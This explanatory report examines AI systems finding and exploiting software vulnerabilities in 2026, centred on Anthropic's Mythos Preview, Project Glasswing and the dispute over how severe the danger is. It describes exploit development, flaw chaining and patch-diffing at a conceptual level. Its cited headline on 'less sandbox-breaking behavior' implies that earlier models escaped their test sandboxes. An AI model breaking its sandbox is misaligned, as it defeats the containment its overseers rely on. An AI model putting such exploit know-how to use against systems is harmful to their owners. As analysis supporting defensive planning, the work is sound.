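# Planning for AI-Driven Discovery of Software Vulnerabilities When Its Severity Is Disputed

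## Software flaws, the AI systems that find them, and the dispute of 2026

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, such as handing over another person's files or giving a stranger control of the machine. Every large program has some. Finding them used to take skill that few people had, which gave everyone else some protection. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for some of them. Security specialists disagree about how new and how dangerous this is, and whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Banks, governments and maintainers of widely used software have had to plan while the dispute continues.

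### The life of a vulnerability

FreeBSD is a free operating system, common on servers. About seventeen years ago, a programmer added a routine that copies part of an incoming network message into a fixed-size block of memory. The routine checks the message's length against a limit larger than the block, so a message that is too long spills into the memory next to it. This never mattered in ordinary use, but anyone on the internet who knew of the flaw could have taken full control of a server that ran the affected file-sharing service, without a password. An AI model found the flaw, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

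Until that discovery, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix ready, usually because it does not know about the flaw. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes a black market that trades zero-days alongside stolen passwords and ready-made hacking tools. A criminal or an intelligence service that found the FreeBSD mistake in 2015 would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

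To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. Developing an exploit is separate from finding the flaw and often harder, and some flaws never get one. The same Anthropic team found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, but judged that it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. By contrast, the model itself wrote a complete exploit for the FreeBSD flaw.

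A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus another 45. The flaw also gets an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. Each entry comes with a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Aldasoro and colleagues explain that the highest score is 10 and that nine or more counts as critical. The worst scores go to flaws that an attacker can exploit easily, without privileged access, and with serious effects. The FreeBSD flaw fits that description closely, but the FFmpeg flaw does not, since it mostly allows someone to crash the program.

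The maintainers then write and publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, and installation is slow. Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos reveals security gap* (2026) describes staff filing tickets, patching one system after another and checking that nothing connected to it breaks. Some equipment, including industrial machinery and household appliances, is rarely patched. Finding flaws faster does not increase an organisation's or project's remediation capacity, which is the number of vulnerabilities it can check, fix and install fixes for in a given time.

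Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Once it is public, attackers can target any machine that hasn't installed it without having to discover the flaw themselves. Security people call a flaw at this stage an N-day, because some number of days has passed since it became public, and Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. Maintainers therefore cannot protect owners who update quickly without exposing owners who update slowly. In the past, the labour of turning a patch into an exploit limited this risk. AI now threatens to remove that labour. Outside testers told Anthropic that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

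### How people found flaws before, and what an AI agent does

The oldest method of finding software flaws is the manual audit, in which a specialist reads the code to look for mistakes. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report.

All of these methods leave gaps. Auditors have limited hours and tend to skip files they assume someone has already checked. Fuzzers depend on luck and on visible failure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing ran the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without raising an alarm. A login page that admits the wrong person does not crash, so a fuzzer does not detect the flaw.

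An AI agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Carlini and colleagues put their agent in an isolated computing environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated the process. It ended by either reporting a flaw, with a demonstration, or stating that it had found none. Before the search, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. They then assigned separate copies of the agent to separate files, starting with the most promising. A final copy reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

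Unlike a fuzzer, the agent works from what the code is supposed to do. It differs from a human audit mainly in being cheaper and more persistent. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. An automatic tool can confirm that a memory-corruption flaw is real, but no such tool exists for logic errors, so a person has to judge them.

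AI systems were already finding software flaws before Anthropic's announcement. The security firm AISLE had run a system of the same general design since mid-2025, and Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* credits it with more than 180 externally validated CVEs, including some in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

### April 2026 and the months after

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company said Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to the eleven outside launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,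 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The purpose was to create an access lag, a period in which defenders have a strong model and attackers do not yet have one as capable. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but thought attackers could have it first if AI companies released such models carelessly.

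Critics answered within days. Fort, of AISLE, reported that cheap models anyone can download recovered much of the published analysis once someone had isolated the relevant code. AISLE competes with Anthropic in this business, and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a financial interest in the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. A week after the announcement, Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding over 500 zero-days. Others worried more about who controlled the model than about the size of the advance. Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that such a tool should not be governed only by its maker's private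 judgment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks and, as Aldasoro and colleagues report, scored slightly higher on the hardest of the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks. On 2 June Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations to the project and that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Later that month it launched Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that limits what users can do (*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*). In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

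Three more releases followed in November. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, to a small group of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) also reports that Google had begun to offer vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions. On 9 November, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both are the same underlying model, available to everyone as Fable, with safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Pogorelec (2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*) that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third of what Anthropic charged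 for Mythos Preview in April. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 17 November OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra, which has further gains in cyber skill, to its ordinary paid products.

The model at the centre of the April dispute is no longer among the leading models. The dispute continues because most of the disagreements were never specific to one model.

### Three claims

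The overstatement claim is that public accounts exaggerate how much AI has added to vulnerability discovery and its dangers. Its supporters point out that cheaper models spot some of the same flaws, and that outsiders could inspect few of the reported finds in April.

The step-change claim is that AI capability rose well above its earlier trend. The case for it relies on exploit development, where Mythos Preview often succeeded without human help and Opus 4.6 almost never had.

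The attacker-advantage claim is that AI shifts the offence-defence balance towards attackers, so that they can achieve more against defenders for the same effort on each side. Proponents argue that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

People combine these claims in different ways. Carlini and colleagues believe the jump is real but expect defenders to win eventually. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, the security writer Schneier and Barath Raghavan call Mythos a "real but incremental step" but still expect perhaps a few years of constant hacks before defenders win.

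### Why the money came before the answer

The evidence that would settle the dispute arrives late, partly because details of flaws are deliberately withheld. When Anthropic made its announcement, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found had no patch, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some, it published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that can later be used to prove the document existed, but a sceptic can't use it to check the claims before the document is released. Under the 90-plus-45-day rule, the details of a flaw reported on 7 April could have stayed private until 20 August. Measurement also lags. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's capabilities in this field, and warns that they are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure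 them.

Banks could not wait for the dispute to be settled. They run on long chains of their own software, open-source code and outside suppliers' products, and they are so closely connected that one failure can spread. Replacing an old system or speeding up patching takes far longer than the few weeks that separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. A bank that spent at once risked paying to counter a danger that the sceptics thought inflated. Postponing the decision had the same effect as holding back the budget, and if the pessimists were right, the bank would have to start the work while under attack.

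Governments also had an economic reason to act. A bank that finds a flaw in shared code pays for the search, but every other user of the code benefits, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms left to themselves to invest too little in searching. They write that some central banks were reportedly questioning banks about their exposure in April. In May the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to share information and map the risks, and in June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged leaders to speed up patching. Companies were also spending on AI cybersecurity. Shao cites a September forecast by the research firm Gartner that put worldwide spending at $51.3 billion for 2026, up from $25.9 billion the year before.

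Maintainers received the reports whichever side of the dispute was right. Somebody has to check each one, and false reports take time too. Fort blames a flood of them for the end of the bug bounty at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic itself said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching. The research group Epoch AI counted more than three and a half times as many high- and critical-severity entries in the public catalogue that month as the highest monthly total before the announcement. Anthropic's $4 million was meant to help maintainers with this work, which had already begun to arrive. Of that, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

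## What "severity" can mean

A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports and a bank worried about theft can both call AI-driven discovery severe and mean different quantities. Part of the dispute comes from using a figure for one quantity as evidence about another. For example, Anthropic's total of more than 10,000 serious flaws counts findings. That total depends on both the model's skill and how much the partners spent on searching, and it does not measure attacks.

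### Six quantities

| Quantity | Definition | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery skill | Probability that a system finds a given real flaw, on a fixed budget and without hints | Hand over code with known flaws, hide their descriptions, and count how many the system finds |
| Exploit-development skill | Probability that a system turns a flaw it has been told about into a working exploit | Hand over a description of each flaw and count the working exploits |
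| Yield per dollar | Distinct, valid vulnerabilities found, divided by the full cost of searching and checking | Divide the flaws that independent reviewers confirm by the bill for computing and reviewers' time |
| Flaws disclosed | Vulnerabilities that become public in a given period | Count new CVE entries |
| Flaws used in attacks | Vulnerabilities that attackers use against real victims, up to a fixed number of days after disclosure | Count CVEs with a public report of an attack by day 90 |
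| Losses | Money and other damage that victims suffer from those attacks in a given period | Add up breach reports and insurance claims |

Benchmarks can separate discovery from exploit development. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a test with 72 real flaws from 12 software projects. In one mode, the AI agent gets the code with no hints about the flaw. In another, it gets a description of the flaw and only has to build the attack. An agent that succeeds with the description but fails without it is weak at discovery.

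*ExploitGym* (2026) tests only exploit development, using 898 real flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's score is only 17%, but some of the flaws don't allow an attacker to take control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assumes that about 65% do, based on an estimate from the benchmark's creators, which puts the score at about 27%. *ExploitBench* (2026) instead gives partial credit, because making a program crash is far easier than controlling what it does next.

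Discovery skill is harder to measure. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which leading models still had much room to improve. Public flaws are also an unreliable test, because a model may have already seen the advisory and the fix. Heldt, Turk and colleagues therefore used five nonpublic software environments in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026).

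Yield per dollar depends mostly on the cost of checking the findings. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them took $128,000 of engineers' time. The scan made up about 0.25% of the total, which did not include the cost of fixing anything.

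A figure for "flaws found" also means little unless its author names the stage, because counts fall sharply between the first finding and the fix. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. Many of those reports had skipped the outside review, some at the maintainers' request. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar reduction in a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, where thousands of raw findings became 99 checked reports for six projects.

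Someone must also decide to disclose a flaw, so Mosk treats the number of CVEs as a joint result of discovery, checking and disclosure. To measure attacks, Mosk uses two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one from the security firm VulnCheck. It tracks each flaw for the same number of days after publication, because recent flaws would otherwise look safer when attackers had only had less time to exploit them. The catalogues record when an attack became publicly known, which can be long after it began. Mosk also separates attacks from public exploit code, which researchers often write as a demonstration and criminals may never use.

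Losses are furthest from anything an AI benchmark measures. In *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality*, Grossman (2026) goes through a typical criminal campaign, from scanning for targets to collecting the ransom. Grossman argues that finding flaws and writing exploits are not the hard parts, and that criminals already have more exposed machines and working exploits than they can use. Grossman's employer sells a product for picking out the few flaws that lead to losses, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. The argument also covers only attackers who want money, and an intelligence service after one target may well need a new flaw.

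### From flaws to harm

A simple product connects these quantities:

**harm = flaws found × share exploitable × share reached by an attacker before owners install the fix × average loss**

Here, a flaw is exploitable if someone could build a working exploit for it. The average loss is the total damage divided by the number of flaws that attackers reach in time.

In an invented country, companies learn of 1,000 flaws in a year, of which 20%, or 200, are exploitable. Attackers reach 5% of those in time, so they use ten. At an average loss of $2 million per flaw, the harm is $20 million. The next year AI finds ten times as many flaws, but many of the new ones are minor, and the exploitable share falls to 5%, or 500 of 10,000. If attackers still reach 5% of the exploitable flaws and the average loss stays the same, they use 25 and the harm is $50 million. A headline about the tenfold rise in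 flaws would exaggerate the danger, because harm rose only 2.5 times. A sceptic would be right that most of the new flaws were minor, but the damage would still have more than doubled.

To keep harm at $20 million, the companies would have to cut the share that attackers reach from 5% to 2%. That is difficult when reports have risen tenfold and staff has not. If the backlog pushed the share up to 10% instead, harm would reach $100 million. Remediation capacity therefore links the first factor to the third. Good sorting would help a great deal, because a company that could tell which 500 flaws were exploitable would have 2.5 times as many urgent fixes as the year before, rather than ten times as many.

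It is unclear whether the exploitable share of discovered flaws falls as searching gets easier. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, reports that new findings tend to be less serious, but curl is among the most heavily audited programs, so its worst flaws may already be gone. Mosk compared the large companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that did not, and found that disclosures of high-impact flaws rose at least as fast as disclosures overall. The same was roughly true of flaws that a stranger can use over a network without an account. Disclosures more than doubled. Mosk detected no change in the number of flaws that attackers used, but the data cannot rule out a moderate rise.

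The formula ignores who found the flaw. A criminal who finds one first will probably use it, while a company that finds one in its own online service can repair it before anyone else knows. It is better to calculate separately for flaws found by attackers and flaws found by defenders, then add the results. A single year's total also leaves out the later harm that defenders prevent by finding a flaw before an attacker does. Mosk points out that the benefit of finding a flaw depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

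### The score of one flaw and the severity of a change

In security, "severity" usually means a single flaw's score under the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The system combines base metrics, which describe the flaw itself; threat metrics, which can change over time; and environmental metrics, which depend on the user's own systems. If the threat and environmental metrics are left blank, the formula uses the worst case for both. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high", the band just below "critical".

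None of this describes a change in the whole system. A flaw's base score is the same whether ten machines or ten million run the software, and whether their owners patch in a day or never. Adding scores doesn't help either, because two flaws that score 5 are not equivalent to one that scores 10. In the invented example, the average score would probably fall in the second year because most of the new flaws are minor, even though the damage rose to $50 million.

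Scores also depend on who gives them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data, and maintainers had rated only a small part of the ledger. But Anthropic itself reported in May that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the model's high or critical ratings and agreed with 62.4% of them. A planner who reads "10,000 high or critical" should ask who rated the flaws before using the number in a formula.

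### Why the three claims do not lie on one scale

The claims about severity don't fit on a single line from "hype" through "real jump" to "attackers win", although public argument tends to arrange them that way. The overstatement claim is that AI can do less than people said. The step-change claim is that it can do more than the earlier trend predicted. Both are mainly about capability, meaning skill and yield, while the attacker-advantage claim is about consequences.

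The claim that Anthropic overstated the change and the claim that there was a step change can both be true. Anthropic announced a leap in both discovery and exploit development. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on an index made up mostly of exploit-development tests. For discovery, Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise in reported flaws came from a better model and how much from a sudden increase in spending. On that evidence, Anthropic was right about exploit development but claimed more about discovery than the public data supported.

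Capability does not determine who benefits, either. Even useless AI output can help attackers by adding to the flood of worthless reports that Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described in March. Stenberg shows one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the sender had made up the crash. Each such report to curl took hours to check, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). The benefit to attackers is a straightforward inference, since maintainers who spend hours on an imaginary flaw have less time for real ones, which then stay open longer.

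A large gain in capability can help defenders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla writes the browser's code and ships the updates itself. By late May, maintainers of other open-source projects, who are often volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them, though many of those reports were recent. The results differed largely because of who had to fix the flaws and how much time they had.

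A direct comparison of the two sides' skills gives no general answer. Heldt and colleagues scored AI models on attacking software and on repairing it. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of their five nonpublic environments and lower in three. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects AI discovery to eventually leave attackers with few unknown flaws, but expects AI exploit development to mostly help attackers. If so, someone who accepts the step-change claim still needs to know which skill improved sharply.

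The claims do limit one another in extreme cases. If AI had added nothing to discovery or exploit development, the claim that it gives attackers an advantage would have to rest on side effects such as the fake reports.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI system finds a routine that writes past the end of its memory block, but no part of the program ever passes it data from outside. Finding this flaw shows discovery skill, and it counts as a true positive on Anthropic's dashboard, which includes flaws in code that is not typically reachable. It adds no harm for now because an attacker can't use it. It could become exploitable if a programmer later connects the routine to the network, so an easy repair can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings as real, but that figure doesn't measure how many could be exploited. In Stenberg's experience, AI finds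 bugs very well but is still weak at judging whether they matter for security.

Suppose a new model finds only flaws that existing models can find, but at a hundredth of the price. *HoF-Bench* (2026) sets out to test something similar by checking whether systems without the most advanced models can rediscover flaws that AISLE's scanner found first. All its authors had ties to AISLE. The cheaper model would add nothing to discovery skill, so a sceptic could fairly say that nothing has advanced. Its effect on yield depends on how spending is split between scanning and checking the results. In the Contrast Security example, cutting the cost of the scan from $315 to $3.15 would leave the $128,000 cost of checking unchanged. A model that costs the same as before but raises fewer false alarms would save far more, and Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms account for much of Mythos Preview's practical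 advantage in discovery.

The price still matters to people who could not afford the search before. Chauvin argues that a cheap model of ordinary skill could find many flaws if it were run everywhere, because nobody had ever examined most of the code that Mythos Preview scanned. Attackers can run such a model too. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, expects them to have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones. But an attacker who tries candidates on live systems needs only one to work, while a maintainer has to answer every report.

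The formula counts flaws individually, which doesn't work for the last case. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tested Mythos Preview, reported that it could chain several low-severity flaws into one high-severity exploit. Each flaw alone might score 3 and count as unexploitable, yet together they could give an attacker control. A planner who discards everything below 7.0 would miss the chain. For such flaws, it makes more sense to count routes to a damaging result than individual flaws, and fixing any flaw that a route depends on closes that route.

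## The claim that the danger is overstated

Fort, Tom's Hardware, Garrity and Stenberg have each made only part of the case that the danger is overstated, and they disagree about how worried to be. Their combined argument has six premises: Anthropic's announced total of severe flaws included some that no one had checked; its most impressive test was easier than it sounded; cheaper models can find the same flaws; AI finds little in well-tested software; most findings never lead to a fix; and the companies that raise the alarm profit from it. Several of these premises concern only the quality of the evidence in April, so they could be correct even if the danger is real.

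### Severe flaws that nobody had checked

Anthropic extrapolated its April claim of "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws from 198 reviewed reports. Claude had rated the severity of each finding, and the contractors who read those reports agreed exactly with its rating in about 90% of cases. Anthropic inferred that most of the other ratings were right too. Tom's Hardware considered that sample far too small to support the headline claim. It contrasted the claim with a separate sweep of about 7,000 open-source targets, in which Mythos Preview caused around 600 crashes but found only ten severe flaws.

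The sample's main weakness is how reviewers choose the reports. If they begin with the most promising ones, their results are a poor guide to the rest, and Anthropic does put findings that look critical or high in severity at the front of the queue. The sample's size matters less, because in a random sample of 198, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

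Later reviews supported the word "thousands" but not all of the ratings. By late May, outside firms had confirmed more than 1,000 high or critical flaws. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's estimate that nearly 3,900 of the roughly 6,200 flaws the model had rated high or critical would keep that rating after review, based on the 62.4% of such ratings that reviewers had upheld so far. Maintainers are stricter than those reviewers. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). At that rate, about 3,500 of the 6,200 would keep their rating. The true number could be lower, because maintainers usually rate a flaw only when they think it deserves a public advisory.

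Most of the candidates still have no outside review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) put the number of unreviewed candidates at 21,119 of 23,019 in May. By November that number had grown to 31,590, although the firms had reviewed more than three times as many candidates as they had by May.

### A browser without its sandbox

Anthropic's best-known evidence on exploit development came from tests on the Firefox browser. Its researchers asked Mythos Preview to write working exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72.4% of the total. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

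Critics pointed to details in the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. On a real machine, an attacker would need another flaw to get past it. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which were unusually easy to exploit. When the researchers removed those two flaws, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

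The 72.4% figure therefore does not measure the chance that Mythos Preview could exploit a typical browser flaw. The comparison between the models is more reliable, because Opus 4.6 had the same easy flaws to work with and still almost always failed. Picking out the easiest flaw is also part of an attacker's skill, since an attacker needs only one that works. Carlini and colleagues described another browser attack in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws and did escape the sandbox, but outsiders could not check this in April.

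Broader tests have since made the Firefox figure unnecessary. Mythos Preview scored 17% on ExploitGym, which covers far more flaws, or about 27% after Epoch AI's adjustment. These results suggest a general rate far below 72.4% but above 4.4%. Tom's Hardware also wrote that the Linux kernel's layered defences kept the model from exploiting any of the flaws it had found there. Anthropic's public records now include two kernel flaws that the company says let an ordinary user of a machine gain higher privileges.

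### Cheap models and a hint

If cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview did, the April announcement only publicized an existing capability. Fort's company, AISLE, tested this on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, giving eight models the piece of code that contained each flaw. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another partly did.

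Anthropic's agent had started with a whole program, while AISLE gave its models an extract and explained the context. In the OpenBSD prompt, AISLE even identified the faulty comparison and when it fails. AISLE asked the models to reason about exploits but not to build any, and its researchers accepted that building one might require a model like Mythos Preview.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without the hints. Its researchers gave the models tools, pointed them at the files that contained the two flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. The models still mostly failed when the researchers named the function to look at.

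Knowing where to look matters so much because of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model looks excellent when it is shown only the flawed function, but when it scans the whole program, it flags about 500 functions, and someone has to work out which one has the serious flaw.

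Semgrep's experiment is also limited, because a few failures don't prove that a model is incapable. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of a hundred has an 82% chance of missing it 20 times in a row. By comparison, Anthropic ran its agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD.

AISLE answers that other software can narrow down the code. In a follow-up, its researchers built a system that selected pieces of code and passed them to cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano. The system rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but they did not report the same success with the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two.

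Even if AISLE's argument succeeded completely, it would support only part of the claim that the danger is overstated. It would show that Anthropic had exaggerated what was special about its model. But it would also give people reason to worry sooner, because criminals could already search for such flaws at little cost, and withholding Mythos Preview would have given defenders less time than Anthropic hoped.

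### What curl yielded

The roughly 176,000 lines of code in curl have been heavily audited, which makes it a hard target. Before Mythos Preview, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. In May, someone with access to the model scanned the code on the project's behalf and sent the results to curl's lead developer. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

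In the same post, however, Stenberg wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws, and that a project that has never used one will probably discover a large number of them.

When a single scan finds few vulnerabilities, the model may be weak or the program may have few to find. Mozilla found 271 in Firefox, another heavily tested program, which is evidence against the claim that the danger is overstated. Palo Alto Networks also reported a sharp rise in discoveries, but it did not clearly separate Mythos Preview's finds from those of the other models it was using, and it sells security products.

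On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports. Within days the curl team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This is unusually good evidence for a company's account of its own product, because Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand and curl's team judged the findings. But Fort does not name the models inside AISLE's system, so the result can't show that cheap models were enough.

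By October, AISLE's tools had led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person had found in the project, according to Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*. One AISLE audit found 18 of the 22 flaws that curl fixed on 14 October. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its whole history by May, and about 237 five months later. It rated one of the 22 flaws "high" severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Stenberg does not credit a finder in his announcement, so this flaw is not evidence for or against AI.

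Nearly everything else was minor, but that is normal for curl. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) points out that over 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were rated below "high", regardless of who or what found the flaw. The stronger complaint is that AI tools call too many things vulnerabilities.

The clearest example comes from OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced in October. Its reports go to maintainers without human review. curl signed up and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

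| The curl team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of these 45 reports, only 11% described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem of some kind. The second figure is close to the 94.2% "true positive" rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which is a similarly broad measure. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Severity ratings were not the problem this time, since Claude had rated 44 of the 45 low and the other medium. curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability, so it would have accepted more of the reports a year earlier.

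### 37,966 findings and 217 fixes

On 9 November, Garrity published VulnCheck's review of Project Glasswing's first seven months, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026) soon reported the number of fixes in a trade press article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

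Both numbers are accurate, but they come from different records. Anthropic keeps a dashboard of totals for each stage and a ledger of individual findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck keeps its own count of public CVEs.

| Number | What it counts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced | Dashboard |
| 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms reviewed | Dashboard |
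| 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | Dashboard |
| 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly by Anthropic | Dashboard |
| 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers released a fix | Dashboard |
| 7,349 | All entries, including duplicates and withdrawn findings | Ledger |
| 217 | Entries with the status "fixed" | Ledger |
| 442 | CVEs attributable to Anthropic | VulnCheck |
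| 2 | CVEs among those 442 that attackers are known to have used | VulnCheck |

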